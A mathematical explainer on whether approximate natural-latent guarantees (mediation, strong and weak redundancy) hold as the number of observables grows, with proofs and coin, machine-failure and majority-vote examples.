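# Do approximate abstraction guarantees survive as the number of variables grows?

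## The question and the quantities it is stated in

A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model uses to explain data but that does not appear in the data. Temperature is a standard example. Measurements of the positions and velocities of molecules in one corner of a container help to predict the measurements from the opposite corner, because both corners have the same temperature. Similarly, the unknown bias of a die explains why earlier rolls help to predict later ones. Two models can agree on every prediction and still have completely different internal structure, an old worry that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have been developing the theory of natural latents since 2023 to find conditions under which models that agree on predictions must also agree on a latent variable.

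Wentworth and Lorell (2025) pose the problem in *Natural Latents* with two agents, Alice and Bob. Both assign the same probabilities to the observables X1, ..., Xn, which could be the states of n separate chunks of gas or the results of n rolls of a die. Alice explains the dependence among them with a latent ΛA, such as the temperature of the gas. Bob uses another latent ΛB, which may be temperature on a different scale or the full history of all the gas between the chunks, from which Alice's temperature would still follow. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be. A good answer would guarantee that a translation exists between two people, between an old scientific theory and its successor, or between a person and an AI system.

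When its conditions hold exactly, a short theorem about mediating variables settles the question. Real systems meet those conditions only approximately, so the size of the errors matters. When Wentworth and Lorell first published the theory in 2023, they noted that their error bound for n observables gets worse as the system grows. In their 2025 paper, they call the bound for 1,000 rolls of a die "quite poor", again because it scales with n. This is a difficulty for a theory of shared concepts, because a gas has many chunks and people form concepts from many observations. The bound may grow only because of a weakness in one proof, or approximate agreement may actually get worse as the number of variables increases.

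### Measuring uncertainty and dependence in bits

A bag with two trick coins can illustrate most of the quantities involved. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Someone draws a coin at random, without seeing which it is, and tosses it twice. X1 and X2 are the results of the tosses, and Λ is the identity of the coin.

The *entropy* of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), measures uncertainty about its value. Before any toss, the identity of the coin has an entropy of 1 bit. After one toss, the odds are 90 to 10, and the remaining entropy, H(Λ|X1), is 0.469 bits.

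*Relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the average loss, in bits, from using a distribution Q when P is the true one: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)). If the heads-heavy coin is taken for a fair one, the loss is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits per toss. The loss is infinite if an outcome has zero probability under Q but positive probability under P.

*Mutual information*, I(A;C) = H(A) − H(A|C), is the number of bits that A and C share. *Conditional mutual information*, I(A;C|B) = H(A|B) − H(A|B,C), is the number they still share given B. It is zero exactly when A-B-C is a Markov chain, meaning C depends on A only through B. The two tosses agree 82% of the time and share 0.320 bits, but they share none given the coin's identity Λ, so I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

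*Total correlation* extends mutual information to n variables. It is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, ΣH(Xi) − H(X1, ..., Xn). Three copies of one fair bit have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, credits the name to Watanabe and notes that the quantity equals the relative entropy between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals.

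*Total variation distance* is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, Σ|P(x) − Q(x)|, which runs from 0 to 2 (many authors halve it). Between the heads-heavy coin and a fair one it is 0.8. *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (Beiglböck and Zona, 2025) uses a form of Pinsker's inequality that bounds this distance by √(2D), with D in nats (a bit is 0.693 nats). For the coin, D is 0.368 nats and the bound is 0.858, not far above the true value.

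Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation in terms of relative entropy, but *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) points out that there is no general upper bound in the other direction. If P gives 1% to an outcome that Q rules out, and the two otherwise match up to rescaling, the total variation distance is 0.02 and the relative entropy is infinite. So a guarantee in bits yields one in probabilities, but a guarantee in probabilities may give none in bits. Pinsker's inequality is also useless for errors above 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, because its bound then exceeds 2, the largest possible distance. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), a bound due to Bretagnolle and Huber is already better above 1.594 nats. That bound, 2√(1 − e^−D), always stays below 2, but at 20 nats it is only about two billionths below. If the error grows with n, both bounds soon become too weak to be a useful guarantee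 about probabilities.

### Mediation and redundancy

Formally, a latent is a conditional distribution P(Λ|X1, ..., Xn), a rule for drawing Λ given the values of the observables. Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of the observables, so this rule is the only thing each of them can choose.

A latent *mediates* between the observables when they are independent given it. The mediation error is the total correlation that remains, on average, given Λ:

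ΣH(Xi|Λ) − H(X1, ..., Xn|Λ).

For two observables this is I(X1;X2|Λ). Mediation alone is easy to satisfy. Bob could take a complete copy of X1 as his latent, and X1 and X2 would be independent given it, but the latent would contain many details about one chunk of gas that have no bearing on the other.

*Redundancy*, which has a strong and a weak form, rules out such detail. Strong redundancy requires that any single observable reveal the latent nearly as well as all of them together. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* illustrates this with a bucket of water at equilibrium, where a thermometer in any one part gives the temperature of the whole. Weak redundancy requires only that any n−1 of the n observables reveal the latent nearly as well as all n, as 999 rolls of a die give nearly the same estimate of its bias as 1,000. A constant latent satisfies both forms perfectly, but it leaves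 all the correlation between the observables in place. A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or to within a stated error.

Each strength of redundancy also has a stochastic and a deterministic version. X−i denotes all the observables except Xi. The latent satisfies a condition to within ε if the corresponding error is at most ε for every i.

| | Stochastic error | Deterministic error |
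|---|---|---|
| Strong redundancy | I(Λ; X−i ∣ Xi) | H(Λ ∣ Xi) |
| Weak redundancy | I(Λ; Xi ∣ X−i) | H(Λ ∣ X−i) |

The stochastic error counts only what the other observables would add. The deterministic error counts everything about the latent that remains uncertain. For strong redundancy an identity connects them:

H(Λ|Xi) = I(Λ;X−i|Xi) + H(Λ|X1, ..., Xn).

In the bag of coins example, one toss leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the coin. The other toss would remove 0.211 of those bits, leaving 0.258. Relative to the observables, this remainder is private noise. Attaching an unrelated coin flip to a latent such as the temperature of a gas adds a full bit of this noise, which raises the deterministic errors by one bit and leaves the stochastic errors unchanged. A real-valued bias is an extreme case because no finite number of rolls can determine it exactly. This is why *(Approximately)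 Deterministic Natural Latents*, the post that introduced the deterministic version, treats the bias of a die as a latent only "to reasonable precision". When the latent is discrete, a guess of the most likely value of Λ from Xi is wrong with probability at most half the deterministic error in bits.

With two observables, weak and strong redundancy are the same condition, because leaving one out leaves only one. With three or more, they can differ a great deal. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* includes a test with 24 noisy measurements of a single normally distributed quantity, where the noise has half the standard deviation of the quantity itself. Taken as the latent, the quantity mediates perfectly between the measurements. It also comes close to satisfying weak redundancy, since any 23 measurements give only 0.030 bits less information about it than all 24 do (½ log₂ 97/93).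 It is far from satisfying strong redundancy, since a single measurement gives 2.139 bits less than all 24 (½ log₂ 97/5).

Ordinary concepts seem to fit neither standard. In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth concedes that nobody can recognise a dog from one atom, but says that one can still recognise it after discarding far more than one atom. He would like a condition on random subsets of perhaps 2% of the atoms. The obvious version fails because a message can be encoded so that any 2% of the variables are enough to recover it and any smaller set contains no information about it, though the individual variables then have to be enormous.

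The definition has also changed, which makes the literature confusing. The March 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper uses weak redundancy with stochastic errors, while the September version uses strong redundancy with deterministic errors. The September version keeps the example of the 1,000 rolls, in which any 999 give the bias, but the new definition requires a single roll to give the bias, which it does not.

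The choice of version changes what Alice can ask for. If her latent is deterministic, she wants H(ΛA|ΛB) to be small, so that Bob's latent nearly determines hers. If her latent contains private noise, she cannot expect this, but she can instead ask for I(ΛA;X1, ..., Xn|ΛB) to be small, so that her latent adds almost no information about the observables once Bob's is known. In the stochastic case, Alice's rule relates ΛA to the observables and Bob's rule relates ΛB to them, but neither specifies how the two latents are otherwise related. The March version therefore assumes that they are independent given the observables. This holds automatically if Alice's latent is a function of the observables, and she can always ensure it by redrawing her latent from the observables with fresh randomness.

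### The exact case: a table that splits into blocks

Suppose all the errors are zero and there are two observables, X1 and X2. Ignoring private noise, redundancy then requires functions f1 and f2 with Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a deterministic constraint between X1 and X2, in which some feature of one always equals some feature of the other. Mediation adds that X1 and X2 are independent given that feature's value. Under both conditions, the joint probability table of X1 and X2 splits into blocks.

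| | X2 = a | X2 = b | X2 = c | X2 = d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = a | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = b | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = c | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| X1 = d | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The row alone determines the block, and so does the column alone. Within a block, the row gives no further information about the column. In the upper block, for example, X2 takes the value a four times as often as b in every row. The natural latent is the block label. Its entropy here is 1 bit, which equals the mutual information between X1 and X2. Conversely, any table of this shape has an exact natural latent.

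The zeros are essential because if every cell had positive probability, f1(x1) would have to equal f2(x2) for every pair of values, and both functions would be constant. A constant latent mediates only between independent observables. The two tosses from the bag have the probabilities 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, with no zeros, so the identity of the coin can only be an approximate natural latent for them. The same is true of almost any noisy measurement.

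With n observables and strong redundancy, the table becomes an n-dimensional array, its blocks become boxes, and each coordinate on its own determines the box. Weak redundancy allows looser arrangements, in which different constraints bind different subsets of the variables. For example, let X1 and X2 be copies of one fair bit, and let X3 and X4 be copies of another. The pair of bits is an exact natural latent in the weak sense, because any three of the four observables determine both bits, even though no single observable does.

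### Total, per-variable and relative error

When the number of variables n can grow, "a small error" could mean a small total or a small amount per variable. Suppose there are 1,000 observables, each made of a label and a detail. The label is one fair bit, the same for all of them, and it serves as the latent. The observables form 500 neighbouring pairs. The two details in a pair share 0.01 bits of mutual information, and details in different pairs are independent. Each observable determines the label, so redundancy is exact and all the error is in mediation. The *total error* is 500 × 0.01 = 5 bits. The *per-variable error* is the total divided by n, or 0.005 bits. If n doubles with the same pairing pattern, the total error doubles and the per-variable error stays the same.

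The *relative error* divides the total by the information that the variables share, which can be measured in more than one way. The total correlation of the 1,000 observables is 1,004 bits, 999 from the copies of the label and 5 from the pairs, which gives a relative error of 0.5%. Austin also studies the dual total correlation, H(X1, ..., Xn) − ΣH(Xi|X−i), which is the joint entropy minus the part that belongs to each variable alone. The label contributes 1 bit to this quantity instead of 999, so it comes to 6 bits and the relative error is 83%. For two variables, both quantities equal the mutual information, so the two relative errors are the same.

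Alice's question is about one latent with limited entropy, so total error is the natural measure. A proof that Bob's latent leaves at most 5 bits of uncertainty about a label is useless if the label has only 1 bit to start with. But keeping the total error fixed as n grows is a strict requirement, because the per-variable error must then shrink like 1/n. In a uniform material, each new chunk adds a small unexplained interaction with its neighbours, so the per-variable error stays roughly constant and the total grows.

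A bound can depend on n even when the total is fixed. Beiglböck and Zona compare processes that unfold over n steps. When the matching must proceed step by step, without using the future of either process, the bound in Pinsker's inequality gains a factor of √n, and they show that this constant cannot be improved for any n. If the restriction applies in only one direction, a factor of 2 is enough, whatever the number of steps.

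A small per-variable error is a weaker guarantee. Austin derives from an inequality of Marton's that if the total correlation is small compared with n, one can turn a draw from the variables' joint distribution into a draw from independent variables by changing, on average, only a small fraction of the coordinates. That may be enough for predicting bulk properties, but it is not enough for finding every shared concept. If ten variables out of a million are copies of one fair bit and a latent omits that bit, the omission adds 9 bits to the total error but only nine millionths of a bit to the error per variable.

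## An approximate guarantee from two variables

For two observables, Alice's question has a short answer with an explicit error bound. Let Λ and Λ' be any two latents over X1 and X2, with Λ' discrete. Then

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ' that remains for someone who knows Λ. The right side is the mediation error of Λ plus the two deterministic redundancy errors of Λ'. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, the bound becomes ε_med + 2ε_red, the form Wentworth and Lorell use. They call the result "Mediator Determines Redund". A *redund* is a variable that each observable determines on its own.

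*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains the intuition by comparing Λ to a pipe. If Λ is the only pipe between X1 and X2, and the same information is present at both ends, that information must have passed through Λ, so Λ must contain it.

The guarantee requires only that Λ mediate and Λ' be redundant. Here Λ' is Alice's latent and Λ is Bob's. Alice can check that her latent is redundant without knowing anything about Bob's. Bob's latent has to account for the dependence between X1 and X2, but it may contain any amount of other material.

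### The proof, line by line

The proof needs the chain rule, I(A,B;C|D) = I(A;C|D) + I(B;C|A,D), and the fact that extra knowledge never raises entropy on average.

1. H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1). For someone who knows Λ, learning X1 removes I(Λ';X1|Λ) bits of uncertainty about Λ' and leaves H(Λ'|Λ,X1).
2. H(Λ'|Λ,X1) ≤ H(Λ'|X1), because forgetting Λ cannot reduce the uncertainty.
3. I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2,Λ';X1|Λ), because X1 shares at least as much with X2 and Λ' together as with Λ' alone.
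4. I(X2,Λ';X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2), by the chain rule.
5. I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2) ≤ H(Λ'|Λ,X2) ≤ H(Λ'|X2), because nothing can share more bits with Λ' than the uncertainty about Λ' contains, and because forgetting Λ again cannot help.

Putting these lines together gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the same thing with diagrams. They start from X1 ← Λ → X2, which holds to within ε_med. A lemma lets them attach a copy of Λ' to any variable that nearly determines it, and the error rises by at most the entropy of Λ' given that variable. They attach one copy to X1 and another to X2, then drop X1 and X2. The remaining diagram is Λ' ← Λ → Λ', and its error is exactly H(Λ'|Λ). *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an algebraic proof that covers any two disjoint groups of observables, since the argument doesn't require X1 and X2 to be single measurements.

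The inequality is older than natural latents. Matveev and Romashchenko (2025), in *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality*, list it among the well-known inequalities for Shannon entropy. They derive it by adding two nonnegative quantities, which in the present notation are I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ') and H(Λ'|Λ,X1,X2). Apart from the steps that drop Λ from the conditioning, these two quantities are the only source of slack in the proof, and both can be zero.

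The factor of 2 in front of ε_red is unavoidable for two observables. Suppose X1 consists of a label and a flag, and X2 consists of the same label and a different flag. The label and the flags are independent, and each flag has an entropy of 0.01 bits. Let Λ be the label, and let Λ' be the label together with both flags. Λ mediates perfectly. Each observable leaves 0.01 bits of Λ' unknown, because it lacks the other observable's flag. Λ lacks both flags, so it leaves 0.02 bits of Λ' unknown, which is as much as the bound allows.

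H(ΛA|ΛB) depends on a joint distribution over both latents, which neither agent's model contains. But the bound holds for every joint distribution consistent with both agents' rules for drawing their latents, because Bob's rule fixes the mediation error on the right side and Alice's rule fixes the redundancy errors. This doesn't require the independence assumption from the March version of the paper. For readers who distrust such joint distributions, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* suggests replacing the variables with particular strings of data, and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. The proof then works almost unchanged.

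### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so the theorem applies to it in two ways.

Any other mediator nearly determines Alice's latent, so hers is approximately the smallest mediator. In the block table above, Bob could use a copy of X1 as his latent. This copy has 2 bits of entropy and determines the block label, which has only 1 bit. In the approximate case, the guarantee depends on Bob's mediation error and Alice's redundancy errors, but not on Alice's mediation error.

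A natural latent also nearly determines any other redundant variable, so it is approximately the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent nearly determines the other. If all errors are 0.01 bits, neither leaves more than 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the other. Wentworth and Lorell describe such latents as approximately isomorphic.

"Smallest" and "largest" can also be stated in bits. If Λ is a constant, the theorem reduces to H(Λ') ≤ I(X1;X2) + 2ε_red, so no redundant variable can have much more entropy than the information that the observables share. Another inequality on Matveev and Romashchenko's list, I(X1;X2) ≤ H(Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ), shows that any mediator has at least I(X1;X2) − ε_med bits of entropy. The entropy of a natural latent must lie between these limits. If X1 and X2 share no more than ε_med bits, even a constant is a natural latent,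 and the guarantee is trivial.

### Why Alice needs redundancy

The converse also holds. If Alice's guarantee holds for every mediator Bob could choose, it holds when his latent is a copy of X1, which is a mediator because X1 and X2 are independent given X1. It also holds when his latent is a copy of X2. Both H(ΛA|X1) and H(ΛA|X2) must therefore be small, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice's latent mediates. This assumption is necessary because a constant would otherwise satisfy the guarantee, since any latent of Bob's determines it.

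The converse also limits how much a better proof could tighten the bound. Let δ be the worst-case uncertainty about Alice's latent over all of Bob's exact mediators. Bob's mediator can be a copy of X1 or of X2, so δ is at least the larger of Alice's two redundancy errors. The theorem bounds δ by their sum, which is at most twice the larger error and therefore at most 2δ.

### Two batches of coin flips

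Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias. Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 and X2 are the two batches of flips, Λ is the bias, and Λ' is the median of the first batch.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. X1 determines its own median exactly. X2 determines it only approximately, because a nearly fair coin may give more heads in one batch and more tails in the other. Wentworth and Lorell sum over all possible pairs of head counts and find a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. As a rough check, they note that a batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is that close to one half. This has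 a prior probability of about 0.06, and the median then has up to 1 bit of entropy.

With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the guarantee is that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. This bound counts 0.058 twice, once for each redundancy error, although one of those errors is zero. Using each error's own value gives 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits, an improvement that Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise.

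The true value of H(Λ'|Λ) is smaller still. A normal approximation puts it at about 0.041 bits, lower than 0.058 by a factor of √2, because predicting the first median from the second batch involves the sampling noise of both batches, while predicting it from the bias involves the noise of only one. The figure of 0.058 bits guarantees that Carol could name the median from the bias with at most a 2.9% chance of error, and the actual chance is about 1.3%.

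The median is not a natural latent here. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median has only 1 bit of entropy, so at least 2.9 bits of dependence remain given the median. The theorem guarantees only that the bias nearly determines the median, because the median is redundant but does not mediate. We can infer little about the bias from the median beyond which side of one half it is probably on.

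### Adding observables

Now let there be n observables, and let Λ' satisfy strong redundancy, so that each one nearly determines it. The proof uses only two observables, and any two will do:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ the minimum over i ≠ j of I(Xi;Xj|Λ) + H(Λ'|Xi) + H(Λ'|Xj).

If the latents stay the same, another observable only adds pairs to choose from, so the minimum over pairs cannot rise. The mediation error of a pair is also never greater than that of the whole system. The bound ε_med + 2ε_red is therefore dimension-free, meaning that it holds for every n and contains neither n nor the number of values the observables can take.

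This seems to conflict with Wentworth and Lorell's remark that their bound for 1,000 rolls of a die scales with n. The remark appears to be left over from the March version, which used weak redundancy. For the die rolls, ε_med is zero, and no other term in the September theorem could grow merely because n does.

A difficulty remains with ε_med, which is a total and so grows with n in a uniform material. A further derivation, which goes beyond Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, removes this growth from the bound. Take n to be even and divide the observables into n/2 disjoint pairs. The total correlation given Λ then splits into the correlation within pairs and the correlation between pairs:

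ΣH(Xi|Λ) − H(X1, ..., Xn|Λ) = Σ I(X2k−1;X2k|Λ) + [Σ H(X2k−1,X2k|Λ) − H(X1, ..., Xn|Λ)],

where k runs from 1 to n/2. The bracket is the total correlation between the pairs, treated as single variables, so it cannot be negative. The mediation errors of the n/2 pairs therefore add up to at most ε_med, and at least one pair has an error of 2ε_med/n or less. Using that pair in the theorem gives

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ 2ε_med/n + 2ε_red.

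In the earlier example, 1,000 observables all reveal a common label. If Bob's latent has a total mediation error of 5 bits, this bound implies that it leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the label, even though an error that large seemed to make the guarantee useless.

Other ways of splitting the total correlation improve the constants. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) writes it as the sum I(X1;X2) + I(X1,X2;X3) + ..., which has n−1 terms. Given Λ, the term that introduces Xk is at least I(X1;Xk|Λ), so some pair has a mediation error of at most ε_med/(n−1), whether n is odd or even. This bound cannot be improved in general, because for n copies of one fair bit and a constant Λ, the total is n−1 bits and every pair shares 1 bit.

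The factor of 2 on the redundancy error also shrinks if all the observables enter the calculation at once. An identity in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) gives the amount by which a variable Y reduces total correlation as ΣI(Xi;Y) − I(X1, ..., Xn;Y). Set Y = Λ' and condition everything on Λ. The reduction is then at most ε_med, since no more than that was there to remove. Each I(Xi;Λ'|Λ) is at least H(Λ'|Λ) − H(Λ'|Xi), and I(X1, ..., Xn;Λ'|Λ) is at most H(Λ'|Λ). Rearranging gives

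(n−1) H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ΣH(Λ'|Xi).

For n = 2, this is the original theorem. For large n, the bound on H(Λ'|Λ) approaches the mediation error per variable plus the average redundancy error. The table compares the three bounds for a mediation error of 0.005 bits per variable and redundancy errors of 0.02 bits.

| n | Total mediation error (bits) | ε_med + 2ε_red | 2ε_med/n + 2ε_red | All observables at once |
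|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.04 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

This is because leaving out a bit that all n observables carry would add n−1 bits to Bob's total mediation error, which is more than an error of 0.005 bits per variable allows.

The last column does not fall to zero, and a better proof could not change that. Suppose all the observables carry the same rare flag, with an entropy of 0.005 bits, and Bob's latent omits it. For any large n, his mediation error per variable is just under 0.005 bits, and his latent leaves 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the flag. A fixed redundancy error has the same effect. In the example of the label and the private flags, suppose there are n observables and each flag has an entropy of 0.02/(n−1) bits. Each observable then leaves 0.02 bits of Λ' unknown,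 and the label leaves slightly more than 0.02, however large n is.

### The price of strong redundancy

All of this depends on single observables that nearly determine the latent. A chunk of gas large enough to have a well-defined temperature meets this condition if Alice rounds the temperature sensibly, but a single coin flip doesn't. Suppose Carol treats her 2,000 flips as 2,000 observables and asks only whether the coin favours heads. The bias answers this with certainty, so the true value of the quantity being bounded is zero. One flip shifts the odds from even to 3 to 1, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The bound from any pair of flips is therefore 1.62 bits, even though the answer contains only 1 bit. Using all the flips at once lowers the bound to 0.81 bits, and more flips would hardly change it.

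The guarantee needs only two observables that reveal Alice's latent, and the others can be irrelevant to it. But the bound then depends on the mediation error of those two, so a small average error over the whole system is not enough. Bob's latent may have a tiny error per variable across a million observables and still fail to explain the dependence between the only two that reveal Alice's latent. One observable is never enough, because a variable that appears only in X1 creates no dependence for Bob's latent to explain, and he can leave it out without increasing the mediation error.

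The latent must also be nearly free of private noise. Lorell (2026), *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gives a computer-checked proof that, for two observables, a noisy latent has a deterministic substitute whose total error is at most a constant factor larger.

With three or more observables, strong redundancy is also more than Alice needs. Bob can no longer rely on a copy of X1, because X2 and X3 may still depend on each other given X1. But he can copy all the observables except one, since that leaves no two variables to be correlated. Alice's guarantee must cover this choice too, so any n−1 observables must nearly determine her latent, which is only weak redundancy. In the earlier example of two fair bits with two copies each, strong redundancy fails, yet applying the theorem to each pair of copies separately shows that any latent that mediates between all four observables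 must contain both bits. Weak redundancy is therefore the condition that the converse supports for larger systems, but its error bound grows with n.

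## Weak redundancy: an error that grows with the number of variables

Under weak redundancy, any n−1 of the n observables nearly determine the latent, but a single observable may reveal almost nothing about it. The proof for two observables gives no useful bound here, because no pair can be used in place of the whole system. In 2023, Wentworth and Lorell proved a separate theorem for this case, with an error bound that grows with the size of the system. A better proof could not remove this growth, because in some examples the latents do differ by that much.

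### The theorem and its diagrams

The 2023 theorem has three conditions. Bob's latent Λ mediates between X1, ..., Xn to within ε_med. Alice's latent Λ' satisfies the stochastic form of weak redundancy, so I(Λ';Xi|X−i) is at most ε_red for every i. The two latents are independent given all the observables, to within ε_ind. Together, these conditions imply that I(Λ';X1, ..., Xn|Λ) is small, so Alice's latent adds little information about the observables once Bob's is known.

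The third condition rules out cases where Alice's latent gives information about the observables only when combined with Bob's. Suppose Bob's latent includes a private coin flip, and Alice's latent records whether that flip matches a certain bit of X1. Alice's latent alone is unrelated to the observables, so it satisfies redundancy trivially, but together with Bob's latent it reveals the bit.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the proof in diagrams, where the arrows into a variable show what it directly depends on. The error of a diagram is the relative entropy between the true distribution and the one that the arrows describe. The proof goes as follows:

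1. Pick one observable, Xi. Join the mediation diagram, in which every observable depends only on Λ, to the redundancy diagram, in which Λ' depends only on X−i. The errors add up to ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind.
2. Rearrange the arrows so that Xi depends only on Λ. The diagram now states that, given Λ, Xi is nearly independent of the other observables and Λ' taken together.
3. Do the same for every observable, which gives n diagrams.
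4. Build one new diagram from all of them, taking the arrows into each Xi from the diagram made for it. The post calls this the Frankenstein rule. In the new diagram, all the observables depend only on Λ, so Λ' has nothing to add.

The number of variables enters at the fourth step. The error of the combined diagram is at most the sum of the errors of its sources, or n(ε_med + ε_red + ε_ind). The post also has a finer version of the rule, which charges each variable only for the diagram that supplies its arrows. This avoids some double counting, but each observable takes its arrows from a different diagram, so there are still n charges to add. (A later correction to the post withdraws one of the rearrangement rules in general, but the rule still holds in the case that this proof needs.)

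### The same bound from the chain rule

The chain rule gives a slightly better bound and shows what the n charges are. Let ε_red now be a bound on the deterministic errors H(Λ'|X−i). As with two observables, this version does not need the independence condition. Write X<i for the observables before Xi and X>i for those after it. Someone who knows Λ and then learns the observables one at a time finds that

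H(Λ'|Λ) = Σ I(Λ';Xi|Λ,X<i) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1, ..., Xn).

Each term in the sum satisfies

I(Λ';Xi|Λ,X<i) ≤ I(Xi;X>i|Λ,X<i) + I(Λ';Xi|Λ,X−i).

The first part on the right measures the dependence between observables that Λ does not explain. It is at most ε_med for each i and zero for the last observable, so these parts contribute at most (n−1)ε_med.

The second part is a small leak: what Xi still reveals about Λ' when Λ and all the other observables are known. It equals H(Λ'|Λ,X−i) − H(Λ'|Λ,X1, ..., Xn). Adding the n leaks to the final term of the first equation therefore gives at most ΣH(Λ'|X−i). The result is

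H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ (n−1)ε_med + ΣH(Λ'|X−i) ≤ (n−1)ε_med + nε_red.

For n = 2, this bound reduces to the original theorem's ε_med + 2ε_red. Bounding every term separately would give n(ε_med + ε_red) + ε_red, which is nearly the same for large n. The bound here multiplies the total mediation error by n−1, whereas the best bound under strong redundancy divides it by n−1.

The leaks also appear in an exact identity, which follows from two of Austin's results on dual total correlation (DTC):

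I(X1, ..., Xn;Λ') + DTC(X1, ..., Xn|Λ') = DTC(X1, ..., Xn) + Σ I(Xi;Λ'|X−i).

If Λ' mediates exactly, the second term on the left is zero. The information that Λ' carries about the observables is then their dual total correlation plus the sum of its n stochastic redundancy errors. Austin also proves that no exact mediator can carry less information than the dual total correlation. The redundancy errors of an exact mediator therefore add up to the amount by which its information exceeds this minimum, and Alice's latent can contain that much information missing from Bob's.

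### A thousand rare failures

Suppose 1,000 machines fail independently, each with a probability of 1/1,000 on any given day. The observables are 1,000 bits that record which machines failed today. Bob's latent is a constant, which mediates exactly because the failures are independent, and is trivially redundant. Alice's latent is the complete list of failures. It also mediates exactly, because the list determines every bit and so leaves no correlation between them.

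Alice's latent also comes close to satisfying weak redundancy. The records of 999 machines give the whole list except for one entry, and that entry is almost certainly "no failure". Its entropy is

h(1/1,000) = 0.0114 bits,

where h(p) is the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability p.

Both agents therefore have natural latents in the weak sense, with no mediation error and redundancy errors of at most 0.0114 bits. Yet Bob's latent leaves 1,000 × 0.0114 = 11.4 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Someone with the records of 999 machines can guess the full list correctly 99.9% of the time, but with only Bob's latent, their best guess is that nothing failed, which is right on 37% of days.

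The bound nε_red is also exactly 11.4 bits, so the example attains it. With n machines and a failure probability of 1/n, the gap is nh(1/n), or about log₂ n + 1.44 bits. For a million machines, each redundancy error is only 0.00002 bits, but the gap is 21.4 bits. As n grows, each error tends to zero while the gap between the latents keeps increasing.

For two observables, given any of Bob's exact mediators, the uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most twice her larger redundancy error. With n observables and weak redundancy, the factor is n instead of 2, and the machines show that it can't be smaller.

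The factor on the mediation error is also unavoidable. Austin uses a set of variables constrained to add up to zero to show how much replacing a single variable can change the dual total correlation. With bits, an example is a message of 1,000 fair bits plus a check bit that makes the number of ones even. Any 1,000 of the 1,001 bits determine the remaining one, so a full copy is an exact natural latent in the weak sense. Let Alice's latent be this copy, and let Bob's be the same copy, except that it is blank one time in a thousand, at random. When Bob's copy is blank, the total correlation of the observables is 1 bit, so his average mediation error is only 0.001 bits. But a blank copy leaves all 1,000 bits of the message unknown, so the average uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is 1 bit, which equals (n−1)ε_med.

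### The majority of 1,001 coins

The same problem occurs even when the latent is a single bit, rather than a long list like Alice's in the machine example. If we toss 1,001 fair coins and let Λ' be the majority result, any 1,000 of the coins determine Λ' unless they split 500 to 500, which has a probability of 0.025. In that case the majority depends on the missing coin, so the average uncertainty is 0.025 bits.

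A constant again mediates exactly between the coins, and it leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the majority. Adding more coins would not change this, even though the redundancy error with a million and one coins is only about 0.0008 bits.

Unlike the list of failures, the majority is not a mediator. Given that heads won, each coin has a 51.3% chance of being heads, and the coins are no longer independent. If 1,000 of them split evenly between heads and tails, the last one must be heads. The total mediation error is 0.54 bits, and it stays near that value as the number of coins grows, approaching 1 − 1/(π ln 2). The coins were independent before, so all of this dependence comes from conditioning on the majority.

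A test on pairs of coins would miss this error. Given the majority, two coins share about 0.0000003 bits of information, and the sum over all 500,500 pairs is only 0.15 bits. Someone who tested mediation on pairs and redundancy by leaving out one coin would find no error above 0.026 bits, and would wrongly conclude that the majority is a natural latent. A single pair was enough under strong redundancy because each member revealed Alice's latent, but here a pair of coins gives almost no information about the majority.

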